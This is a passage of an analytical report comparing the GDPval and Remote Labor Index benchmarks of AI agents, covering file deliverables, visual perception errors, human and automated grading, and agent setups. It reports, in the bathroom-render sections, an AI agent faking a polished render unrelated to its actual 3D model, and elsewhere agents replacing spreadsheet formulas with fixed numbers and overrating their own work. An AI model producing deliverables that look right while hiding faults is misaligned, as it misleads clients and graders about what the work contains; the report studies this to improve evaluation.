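GDPval and RLI both require files, but GDPval's are usually simpler. According to figures from Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval tasks average 1.5 deliverable files, and at least three-quarters have no more than one. RLI's apartment project calls for more than 25. Mazeika and colleagues compared the two sets and found a much wider variety of file types in RLI, where the deliverable can be a layered Photoshop image, a building plan or a playable game. Some file types appear in both sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) describes a GDPval task in which a mechanical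 engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system and delivers a 3D model and slides.

### From the brief to a working file

The agent first has to read the client's files. For the apartment, the client supplies a scanned plan that labels each room with a number and an area in square metres. A separate image shows a door between the living room and the veranda. The agent has to combine the two, redraw the rooms to scale and give the furniture sizes in feet and inches. On similar RLI projects, some of the 2025 agents delivered floor plans that did not match the client's sketches. Such a plan can look neat but be useless to a builder. The agent could have misread the sketch, or understood it and drawn it badly, and the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which.

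An agent can make something visual by clicking through a design program as a person would, writing a script that builds the object from shapes and coordinates, or using an image or video generator. A script gives exact dimensions, but the agent has to work out from numbers how the object will look. A generator produces a polished picture in one step but gives the agent much less control over the details. In RLI's first round, agents with a command line could use Google's video generator Veo 3, and Brand and Burnham point out that these agents therefore had its weaknesses too, such as inaccurate lettering.

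The agent that delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes may have handed in a single clip from Veo 3, which made clips of about eight seconds. The full video would have taken about 60 clips with the same characters and style, and somebody would have had to edit them together. Mazeika and colleagues classed 35.7% of the AI deliverables they analysed as incomplete, a category that also covers missing parts and missing source files.

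The agent then has to export its work in a form the client can use. In 17.6% of cases the files were corrupted, empty or in an unusable format. This cannot explain most of RLI's low scores, because even if all of those files had contained perfect work, the best automation rate in 2025 would have been only about 20%.

A file can also open normally and still be the wrong kind. RLI's training material for evaluators warns about agents that deliver pixel images when the project requires vector graphics. A vector file stores a logo as shapes, so a sign-maker can enlarge it to cover a van. A pixel image of the same logo may look identical on a screen but turns blurry at that size.

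When a project has several files, they also have to be consistent with each other. In one failed project, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. An architect avoids this by making every view from a single 3D model, so the windows stay the same. An image generator draws each view separately, so it may add a window or change the roof. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies in 14.8% of deliverables, especially when agents had used AI generation tools.

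Newer models can make the same mistake in a form that is harder to notice. For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety opened the accompanying 3D model and found a misshapen room without surface textures. An automated grader that looks only at the picture would miss this.

Finally, the agent has to check the result by looking at it, listening to it or, for a game, playing it. A screenshot can show that a game's score display is missing, but not that a sound plays too late. An agent can confirm that a voice-over contains every word of the script without noticing that the voice sounds robotic. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of RLI's failures to agents that could not check their own work and fix the mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites. Poor quality, the most common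 fault at 45.6%, can often be detected only by checking the finished result.

These four overlapping shares show where the failures appeared, which may not be where they began. For example, an agent that misreads a floor plan at the start can produce a set of drawings that is complete and consistent but useless.

### GDPval's scores by file type

If files were difficult in themselves, the models should have done best on the GDPval tasks that required only plain text. They did worst on those. The Decoder took these win rates from OpenAI's chart:

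| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | – |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint slides | 48% | – |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

The Decoder suggests that judges respond to layout, which can help a spreadsheet or a slide but not a plain-text answer. This is consistent with Claude's strength in appearance. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the other tasks, so the comparison mixes the effect of format with the effect of subject. The text scores also rest on few tasks, since PDFs, spreadsheets and the "other" category make up more than 80% of deliverables.

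A win rate compares the AI's work with that of a professional who had to produce the same kind of file. If people also find slides awkward to make, an AI can win with imperfect slides, so the table doesn't show that text is harder for AI to produce. Even when it had to produce a file, the best model still matched professionals about half the time.

Difficulty probably depends more on how much of the result the agent has to see or hear than on the file format. A procedure document is mostly words, so a model can get most of it right without looking at the page. An animation's value lies in its shapes and movement, which the agent has to see. In RLI's sound work, the 2025 agents could already separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment, because they could run software to do it without listening to the song themselves. Transcribing music requires recognising the notes, and agents still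 could not do it in July 2026.

### A stricter test of office files

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on ordinary office files more strictly than GDPval, whose results could suggest that AI has mastered them. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Baidu, took 100 tasks from office workers' real requests and adapted them to protect privacy. Nearly all the deliverables are Word, PowerPoint or Excel files, and the tasks took people 2.3 hours on average. The requests are often short, with important details in the input files, and 77 of the 220 input files are images.

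A program scores each deliverable. It first checks that the file opens, that the user can edit it and that it is usable in practice. A file that fails any of these checks scores zero. Otherwise, the program awards points for each requirement the agent has met and subtracts points for damage that the user would have to repair:

score = *U* × max(0, points earned − penalties) / maximum points

*U* is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise. If a report is worth up to 40 points, an agent that earns 30 but loses 12 for scrambling the existing headings scores 45%. If the user can't edit the report, *U* is 0 and the agent scores nothing.

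| | Average score | Tasks with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.8 | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 50% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 51% |

The low human score shows how severe the marking is. Even this score is a generous estimate of what one person would achieve, because at least two junior workers did each task and Zhou and colleagues used the better result. The models scored clearly lower, and two of them got zero on about half the tasks. A zero can mean that the file was unusable or that penalties cancelled out all the points.

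These scores do not contradict GDPval's. An expert who compares two slide decks can overlook a displaced text box if the analysis is good, whereas the program subtracts points for it. The program also gives no credit for elegance, because Zhou and colleagues removed requirements that were matters of taste. All five models are Chinese, so the study doesn't show what the leading American models could do with the same files. It does show that the need to produce Office files somebody can continue to work on still caused failures in 2026, even without any video or 3D work. The method of control also mattered. In a separate comparison, Kimi K2.6 scored 14.4 when it worked only through code and 0.8 when it could only operate the screen.

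### Missing habit or missing ability

An agent may submit a bad slide because it never looked at the slide, or because it looked and missed the problem. Better instructions could fix the first failure fairly easily, but the second requires a better model or a tool that can find the error another way.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested this on GDPval with GPT-5, which rarely looked at its own work. They wrote a general prompt that required it to convert every page or slide to an image and check for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. For a video, it had to extract still frames. It also had to compare the deliverable with the instructions, open each file before submitting it and repeat the checks after every correction.

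| | Original prompt | With checking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that visually inspected their work | 15% | 97% |
| PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| PDFs with stray black squares | more than half | none |

The change of instructions also raised GPT-5's win rate with judges by five points, which suggests that part of its weakness came from leaving out steps it could carry out when told to.

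Removing the black squares probably didn't require visual checks, because the new prompt also banned a special type of hyphen that some computers display badly, and that rule alone may have been enough. The slides are better evidence of whether visual checks help. Once nearly every agent was checking its files visually, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell by about a quarter, but almost two-thirds still had them. GPT-5 had either missed these errors or failed to fix them. Even the reduction of a quarter may overstate the benefit of visual checks, because Patwardhan and colleagues also improved the scaffold and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

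RLI provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the first round, Mazeika and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its files and check their quality. It completed five projects, as many as Grok 4, which had no such instruction. The models and their tools differ, so the tie does not show that the instruction was useless, but checking clearly did not bring most of Claude's work up to a client's standard.

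For the July 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent as a critic, because agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out, so the critic helps only if it can recognise the faults a client would object to. The Center found that this improved results, but GPT-5.5 still failed on about 94% of projects and Claude Fable 5 on 84%.

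Inspecting an image more doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can use tools to inspect them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same, 60% to 59%. Models often gave wrong answers after inspecting an image at length.

### What models fail to see

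Some of the errors are surprisingly basic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of an image that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time also helped far less with these visual questions than with text. That makes sense if the model misperceives the picture at the start. If it sees six mugs when there are seven, it can reason carefully and still give the wrong answer.

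The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Consistency matters for checking a deliverable because an agent may have to inspect dozens of pages or frames, and a client may refuse the work over a single missed fault.

The 73% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean models get most visual questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, and a different selection could have produced a different share.

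*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different set of questions. It classifies 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. Mistakes in perception caused 53% of them and mistakes in abstract reasoning only 5%, while most of the rest came from faulty inferences about things the picture did not show directly. The perception mistakes included errors about scale, geometry and the direction an object faces, all of which matter in 3D design. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause, so a critic built on a different model might overlook the same flaw as the agent it is checking.

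The newest models still have large gaps in their visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright on 11 of the 21 abilities in *HumanSightBench* (2026), but no model scored above 45.3% on recognising text content. For 16% of the questions, none of the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra gave a correct answer in any attempt.

Still, a poor result on a vision test does not necessarily mean a poor result on paid work. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. People solved 96.1% of them, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. On RLI, Fable 5 completed 38 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15. GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles is only six questions out of 85, but nobody could have predicted Fable 5's large lead on RLI from the puzzle scores.

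One reason may be that an agent can sometimes work out by calculation things it cannot see. If it built a scene with a script, it has the coordinates of every object and can check whether any two overlap. In its checking prompt, OpenAI similarly told GPT-5 to write code that searched for blank pages and overlapping text. Coordinates help much less in judging whether an engagement ring looks well made.

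## How the work is judged

Somebody has to decide whether that ring looks well made. If RLI's judges were harsher than GDPval's, that could explain part of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%, even if the AI's work was equally good in both.

### The two procedures

| | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Experts from the occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Do they know which deliverable is the professional's? | No | Yes |
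| Average time per comparison | More than an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Question | Which deliverable is better? | Does the AI's satisfy the brief as well, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Result | Every comparison counts | The majority of three evaluators decides |

OpenAI removed model names from GDPval's files but did not alter the style or content of the work, so clues to which model produced it remained. Patwardhan and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

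RLI's evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's, and their training covers common faults in AI work, such as unreadable lettering in images. This helps them find problems quickly, but it may also make them more suspicious of the AI's work than of the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues also train evaluators to allow a "zone of acceptable error", which helps the AI. If the freelancer's deliverable has a minor flaw or lacks something unimportant, evaluators must not fail the AI for a similar fault.

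Suspicion probably caused few of the 2025 agents' failures, since so much of their work was corrupted, unfinished or amateurish. It could matter more for work that is nearly good enough, such as Claude Fable 5's ring with its crudely rounded prongs.

RLI's shorter inspections, which have a soft limit of 20 minutes, are also unlikely to explain its low scores. A hurried evaluator is more likely to miss a hidden fault than to imagine one, so haste would tend to raise the AI's score. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as the agents' mistakes become less obvious.

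### What each standard demands

The standards "as good as the professional's" and "acceptable to a client" can lead to different verdicts on the same work. Suppose an AI makes the bakery's price list with every price correct and the logo in place, but the designer's version is more elegant. A GDPval judge would probably prefer the designer's, so the AI would lose. An RLI evaluator could pass the AI's version, because it meets the brief as well as the designer's does and the owner would accept it.

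RLI's standard can also be stricter than GDPval's. If the AI's price list is more attractive than the designer's but leaves out one type of loaf, a GDPval judge may still prefer it overall. RLI's evaluator should fail it, because it satisfies the brief less well than the designer's list. A deliverable can be somewhat less polished than the reference, but it has to satisfy the brief at least as well, so RLI's standard isn't purely a test of acceptability.

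The MIT study of written tasks shows roughly how far apart such standards are. On Mertens and colleagues' scale, 7 meant just usable without edits, 8 meant as good as an average worker's answer, and 9 meant better than that. In the July 2026 data, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Raising the standard from usable to average lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. The drop might be larger on GDPval, where the AI's work is compared with that of a highly experienced expert.

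A competent person would not necessarily score 100% on either evaluation. Somebody as good as the task's author would win only half the time on GDPval, not counting ties. A person's score on RLI is unknown because Mazeika and colleagues did not have a second freelancer redo the projects. A second freelancer would probably pass most of them but would sometimes misread a brief or make a weaker design. The 41.3% that Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026 may therefore be a little closer to human performance than it looks.

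### How bad GPT-5's losing work was

GDPval's headline figure does not distinguish a useless deliverable from a good one that lost to a better one. To find out how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts from the same occupations to rate them. The ratings included "catastrophic", for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and "bad", for work that was unfit for use but not dangerous.

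GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of its comparisons, so it lost 61%. Multiplying each rating's share of the losses by 61% gives its approximate share of all GPT-5's deliverables:

| Rating | Share of ratings of losing work | Share of all deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3% | 2% |
| Bad | 26% | 16% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | 48% | 29% |
| Better than the professional's | 23% | 14% |

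About 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were therefore unfit for use, assuming all those that won or tied were usable. The other 82% would have passed a simple test of acceptability. Replacing GDPval's ranking with that test would have roughly doubled GPT-5's score. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects on RLI, so the gap between the two evaluations would have grown from 37 points to about 80.

The 82% is probably too high. Unlike Mertens and colleagues' scale, this one had no rating for work that is usable after corrections. An expert had to rate a report that needed an hour of repairs either "acceptable" or "bad", and the examples of "bad" were extreme, such as rambling nonsense. Some clients would have sent that report back. RLI requires the AI to satisfy the brief as well as the professional did, which would also exclude some of the weaker work rated "acceptable", such as work that lacked detail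 the client had requested.

GPT-5 would probably have scored between 39% and 82% on GDPval under RLI's rule. Even 39% is more than 20 times GPT-5's RLI score, so a stricter pass mark cannot explain the gap between the two scores by itself. Most of the difference must come from the work and the conditions in which the AI did it.

The experts reviewed only GPT-5's losses, so the last row of the table doesn't show that its score should have been 14 points higher. If they had also reviewed its wins, they would presumably have reversed some of those too.

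### How often judges agree

GDPval's experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a number, *H*: 1 if the expert prefers the AI's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is:

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two experts score 1 if they choose the same winner, 0 if they choose opposite winners, and 0.5 if one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie.

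Two judges who picked verdicts at random, in the proportions of wins, ties and losses that GPT-5 received, would agree about 53% of the time by this measure. The experts agreed 71% of the time, but their advantage over chance is probably smaller than 18 points. The 71% is an average over several models, and the weaker ones lost so often that even judges picking at random would usually agree about them.

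Such disagreement is unsurprising when two deliverables are close in quality and the judges weigh style as well as correctness. It also affects the score, because random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. Suppose an AI's work is better in 30% of comparisons and judges pick the wrong winner 20% of the time. They will correctly choose the AI in 24% of comparisons and wrongly choose it in another 14%, for a measured win rate of 38%.

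RLI's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which sounds much more reliable. But they had to answer a question to which the answer was nearly always no. If two evaluators each pass a random fraction *p* of projects, the chance that they agree on a project is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random, matching Manus's automation rate, would have agreed 95.1% of the time, about as often as the real evaluators did. Someone who failed every project without looking at the work would have matched the official verdict on Manus 97.5% of the time.

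Evaluators can have a high agreement rate whether their judgement is very good or very poor. If two evaluators each pass 25 of 1,000 deliverables at random, they will probably have at most one pass in common, but they will still agree on about 95% of the deliverables. If they are excellent judges and have 20 passes in common, they will agree on 99%, which is only four points higher.

The 94.4% is not good evidence of the skill of RLI's evaluators, but that does not mean they chose at random. They gave written reasons for their verdicts, and many of the faults they recorded, such as a file that would not open, were hardly matters of opinion.

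Mazeika and colleagues provide better evidence from a different exercise, in which evaluators compared two AI deliverables for the same project. Evaluators could choose either one or call them equal, so random choices would have matched about a third of the time. Their choices matched 56.9% of the time, and they chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. GDPval's measure gives half credit for near-agreement, so it would score this as about 75% agreement. On a question without a lopsided answer, RLI's evaluators therefore seem to have agreed about as often as GDPval's experts.

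The usual agreement rate will be a better measure of reliability as agents improve. At an automation rate of 41.3%, chance agreement would be about 52%, so 94.4% agreement would be impressive. However, Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become harder to judge. Scale Labs still lists the original paper's 94.4% on a leaderboard whose top score is 15.8%.

### Checking the verdicts

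When almost everything fails, a few wrong passes can distort the score badly. If evaluators wrongly passed 2% of the unacceptable projects, an agent that produced no acceptable work would score 2%, nearly as much as Manus. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass in the first round, which guards against this, but doing the same for Claude Fable 5.2 takes much more work because 99 of its projects passed.

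The smaller check, for work wrongly marked as failing, could not rule out an error rate as high as 5.8%. At that rate, correcting the errors would have raised Manus's score from 2.5% to about 8%. That would be a large change on RLI's leaderboard, but it would close only about an eighth of the gap to GDPval's 47.6%.

The researchers who checked the verdicts had helped design RLI and used the same standard as the evaluators. Their checks could reveal careless verdicts, but could not show whether the standard itself was too harsh. Testing that would require asking the original clients whether they would have paid for the AI's work.

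### Automated graders

Human judges are slow and expensive, so both groups of researchers have tried to replace them with AI. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, a version of GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Chance alone produces more than half of each figure, so the gap is larger than it looks.

The grader's mistakes were also partly systematic. It agreed with the experts less when judging work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that AI models often favour their own output. A preference for one company's models would still skew the results over hundreds of comparisons, even though random mistakes would largely cancel out.

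OpenAI excluded 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks because the grader could not handle them, including three software tasks that required programming languages other than Python. The grader had no internet access and struggled with sounds other than speech, so it would have been little use for judging RLI's sound effects.

The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate grader for RLI. An agent opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center first tried it on four older agents, which human evaluators had passed on 3.3% of projects overall, and adjusted a single threshold until the grader's pass rate was about the same. It then used that threshold on two newer models:

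| Model | Human evaluators | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

Even if the grader passed all 15 of GPT-5.5's real successes, it also passed 28 projects that people had rejected, about one in eight of GPT-5.5's failures. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

The grader was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it placed both new models well above the older ones. But it put Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only two projects apart, while the human evaluators put them five apart.

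### The bathroom picture

For the apartment project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a render of the bathroom, which shows how a grader can go wrong. Software normally calculates a render from the 3D model, so the two should show the same room. GPT-5.5's picture showed a handsome bathroom unrelated to the misshapen one in its 3D file.

The client could not do much with this. To move the basin or see the room from the door, they would have to change the 3D model and render it again, and the new render would not show the handsome bathroom.

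To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D file in the right program, find the bathroom, turn the view until it matches the picture and notice that the two rooms differ. The Center points out that operating professional software is one of the things today's agents do worst. A grader built from such an agent therefore has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. RLI's human evaluators have an easier job because their web viewer displays the 3D model directly, where they can see at once that the room is wrong.

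This may also explain why a threshold that worked for older agents failed on newer ones. A grader needs no skill in 3D software to reject an empty file or a childish drawing. As models improve, more of their failures look good at first glance, and the remaining faults are in places the grader doesn't inspect properly.

The AI critic that the Center added in July 2026 may have made the problem worse, because it gets agents to fix the faults that an AI can detect. An automated grader that misses similar faults would then find few in the finished work. The Center has not tested this explanation, but it fits the size of the overestimate.

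### Too lenient, too strict

Other automated graders have made similar mistakes on simpler files. *Finch* (2025), a test of finance and accounting work in spreadsheets, used GPT-5-mini to grade two AI agents. The model's grades matched those of human evaluators on 82% of one agent's jobs and 90% of the other's, but the evaluators rejected about a quarter of the work the model passed.

The human evaluators also made mistakes. Some agents had replaced spreadsheet formulas with fixed numbers, which the grader detected and the human evaluators missed. The two versions look the same on screen until someone changes an input and the total doesn't update. Similarly, the fault in GPT-5.5's bathroom is visible only when someone opens the 3D file.

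Automated graders can also be far too harsh. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI models marked real students' projects out of 100, and the researchers compared the marks with those of human teaching assistants. All seven were stricter on average:

| Grader | Average difference from the human mark | Correlation with human marks |
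|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |

Opus 5.5 took off about 41 points too many, but its ranking of the projects was the closest of the seven to the teaching assistants' ranking. Haiku's average mark was nearly right, but it was the worst at telling good projects from bad. The graders used a slightly different rubric and had no report of what happened when the students' code ran, which may explain some of the harshness. Still, how well a grader ranks work is evidently a poor guide to whether it puts the pass mark in the right place.

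This matters less for GDPval-AA, where an AI grader only compares models with each other, than for an automation rate, which depends entirely on the pass mark. If the Center had published its grader's results in July, GPT-5.5 would have appeared to complete nearly three times as many freelance projects as it did.

Graders do much better when the questions are factual. *MKA* (2026), another test of professional tasks, breaks each deliverable into specific requirements, such as a calculated value or a required field. By GDPval's measure of agreement, MKA's automated grader matched human experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts matched each other 99.8% of the time. The grader still failed some correct answers because of unexpected wording or structure, and it sometimes judged interactive work by reading the code without running it. Many RLI projects cannot be reduced to such checks. For example,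 a program can confirm that the Mega Merge game plays a sound when two objects combine, but not that the sound is gratifying, as the client asked.

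## What the AI is given to work with

When GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on RLI in July 2026, it had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work. The agents tested in October 2025 had much less to work with. Every score on GDPval and RLI measures a model together with its tools, budget and time limit, so better conditions may account for part of any rise in scores.

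### The setups of 2025

Mazeika and colleagues used three kinds of scaffold in RLI's first round. Manus and ChatGPT agent were finished products with their own scaffolds. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold with a command line, and the researchers added tools for generating images, speech and video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a scaffold from Scale AI to operate a Linux desktop with a mouse, a keyboard, screenshots and a command line. Desktop sessions ended after one hour by default.

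An hour is short for some of these projects, because rendering a long animation takes just as long for an agent as for a person, even though the agent types faster. Money was probably less of a constraint. The agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and never more than $30, which Scale Labs describes as the maximum budget. They usually stopped with most of that unspent, so a higher limit alone would have changed little.

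GPT-5 cost even less to run on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that it was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the experts, not counting the time and cost of checking its work. The experts averaged 404 minutes and $361 per task, so GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and 76 cents. RLI's agents cost about three times as much per project. They also cost more relative to the value of the work, about 0.4% of the average price compared with 0.2% on GDPval. A tighter budget therefore does not explain RLI's lower scores.

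The conditions also differed between models within GDPval. OpenAI gave its own models extra software libraries for handling files, and ran Claude through Anthropic's app so that it could use a new file-creation feature. That feature may partly explain Claude's lead on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no run of Claude without it.

### Command line or desktop

GPT-5 attempted RLI with both general scaffolds, scoring 1.7% (four projects) with OpenHands and 0.8% (two projects) on the desktop. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models could not yet take full advantage of a desktop.

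The evidence that the desktop made GPT-5 worse is weak. A difference of two projects could easily be due to chance, and the Elo scores were almost equal, at 436.7 for the command-line version and 431.6 for the desktop version. That gap implies evaluators would prefer the command-line version's work in 50.7% of comparisons.

The two setups may also have had different tools. The paper describes the image, speech and video generators as an addition to OpenHands, but Scale Labs writes that all agents had them. If the desktop agent lacked the generators, it would have been at a disadvantage on logos, adverts and voice-overs, which were among the projects that agents were most likely to complete at the time.

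The comparison shows that a whole desktop gave GPT-5 no visible advantage. But the effect of a setup depends on the model using it. A 3D program is of little use to an agent that keeps clicking the wrong button, though it could be valuable to a later model that clicks accurately.

### The setup of July 2026

For its next major round, the Center for AI Safety switched to the scaffolds that developers offer their customers. Anthropic's models ran in the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI's ran in a similar one, Codex CLI. The Center added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing so that the models could also use graphical programs. The virtual computer had Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, Kdenlive for video, MuseScore for sheet music and LibreOffice for documents. Agents could use an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics processor, for rendering and other heavy jobs.

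| | RLI, October 2025 | RLI, July 2026 | GDPval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Scale AI's desktop or the product's own | Claude Code or Codex CLI, plus desktop control | Web search and code execution for OpenAI's models, Anthropic's app for Claude |
| Time limit | One hour by default on the desktop | 24 hours | – |
| Spending per task | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Limit of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 | About $0.76 on average for GPT-5 |
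| Second agent | None | A critic | None in the main results |

Fable 5 had a higher limit because it costs more for the same amount of text, and at $50 more of its projects would have hit the limit than the Center wanted. The higher limit allows a fair comparison of what the models can do, but the comparison is less useful to a client with $50 to spend, who might get a worse result from Fable 5 than its score suggests.

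### Critics and repeated attempts

In July 2026, the critic sent each project back to the first agent, which the Center calls the worker, until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The Center gives no figure for how much this improved results.

A simple model shows what the gain depends on. Suppose each draft is good enough with probability *p*, and the critic approves every good draft but also a fraction *a* of the bad ones. If the worker starts afresh after each rejection and never runs out of money, the share of approved work that is good enough is:

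*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

A worker that gets 10% of its drafts right would get 18% of projects right with a critic that approves half of the bad drafts. With a critic that approves only a tenth of them, it would get 53% right, using about five drafts per project. A larger budget therefore helps much more when the critic is good at finding faults.

Real drafts are not independent, however. If the worker can't model the prongs of a ring properly, its fifth attempt will probably have the same fault as its first. But the critic's comments could make a revision better than a fresh attempt, so the formula can err in either direction.

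Patwardhan and colleagues tried a related method on GDPval. GPT-5 did each task four times, and another copy of GPT-5 looked at the brief, the input files and all four deliverables and picked the best. With four independent attempts and a perfect judge, a model that succeeds 38.8% of the time would have at least one success on about 86% of tasks:

1 − (1 − 0.388)⁴ ≈ 0.86

The actual improvement was much smaller. The researchers don't report the effect of selection separately, but even if it produced the entire five-point gain from the improved prompt and scaffold, that would be only about a tenth of what a perfect judge could have gained by choosing among independent attempts. GPT-5 probably failed the same tasks repeatedly, and it was an unreliable judge of which attempt was best.

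Patwardhan and colleagues also ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Both scored higher with more effort, GPT-5 by up to six points. The settings OpenAI tested on GDPval each changed the score by about five or six points, while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 raised it by 32. Some of that gain came from new tools, but GDPval scores seem to depend mostly on the model.

### Dividing the rise on RLI

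For RLI, the effects of the model and the setup are much harder to separate, because both had changed by the time the best score reached about 16%. Separating them would require running an old model in the new setup, and ideally a new model in the old one. Neither the Center's July results nor Scale Labs' leaderboard includes such a rerun.

Even a complete set of reruns might not give a single answer, as these invented scores show:

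| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% |
| New model | 8% | 16% |

The total rise is 12 points. If the model changes first, it adds four points and the setup adds eight. If the setup changes first, it adds two and the model adds ten. The setup's share of the rise therefore ranges from a sixth to two-thirds, because the new model makes better use of the new tools.

Reasoning effort can have a similar effect. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that draws on Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports scores on the coding benchmark FrontierCode Diamond. Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting. A test run only at low effort would have missed most of the gap between them.

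The July scores give a rough upper limit on how much the new setup helped GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 completed six projects in the older setup, and GPT-5.5 completed 15 in the new one. If GPT-5.5 would have done at least as well as GPT-5.2 in the older setup, the new one added at most nine projects to its score, or just under four percentage points. Chance could shift that figure by several projects, and the limit does not apply to Fable 5, which may have gained more from the same tools.

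Comparisons within the July round are more reliable. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with the same programs and the same 24-hour limit, and Fable 5 completed 18 more projects. Most of that difference probably comes from the model, although Fable 5 also had three times the budget.

A rerun would not be very expensive. If Claude Opus 4.6 attempted all 240 projects with a limit of $50 each, the model would cost at most $12,000. Three evaluators per project, working at the 2025 pace, would need about 137 hours in total. The rerun would be the most useful addition to RLI's published results because it would show whether the new setup alone can raise a score by one point or by five.

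### The November 2026 result

Anthropic published even less about the conditions behind Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%. Its table of scores gives the effort settings, but no budget, time limit or scaffold for RLI. The table also lists 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without naming the software it used. If GPT-6 Astra did not run in Codex, the score could understate what the model can do.

The best comparison is again within the table, where Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1. If both ran under the same conditions, nearly all of the increase came from the model. Anthropic does not confirm that the conditions were the same, but it would be odd to change them between two models in one table.

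A dollar limit also allows more work when prices fall. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. The same budget would buy 25% more tokens, and Fable 5.2 also produces them up to 30% faster. That might allow the AI to complete a few projects that would otherwise have run out of money or time, but it is unlikely to account for 56 of them.

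Fable 5.2 ran below its highest effort setting, so extra effort is unlikely to explain its lead. But LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that the model is less effective at medium and low effort, and justifies its cost only at high effort. Users who choose a cheaper setting would probably see fewer than 41.3% of such projects succeed.

### What is possible and what a user gets

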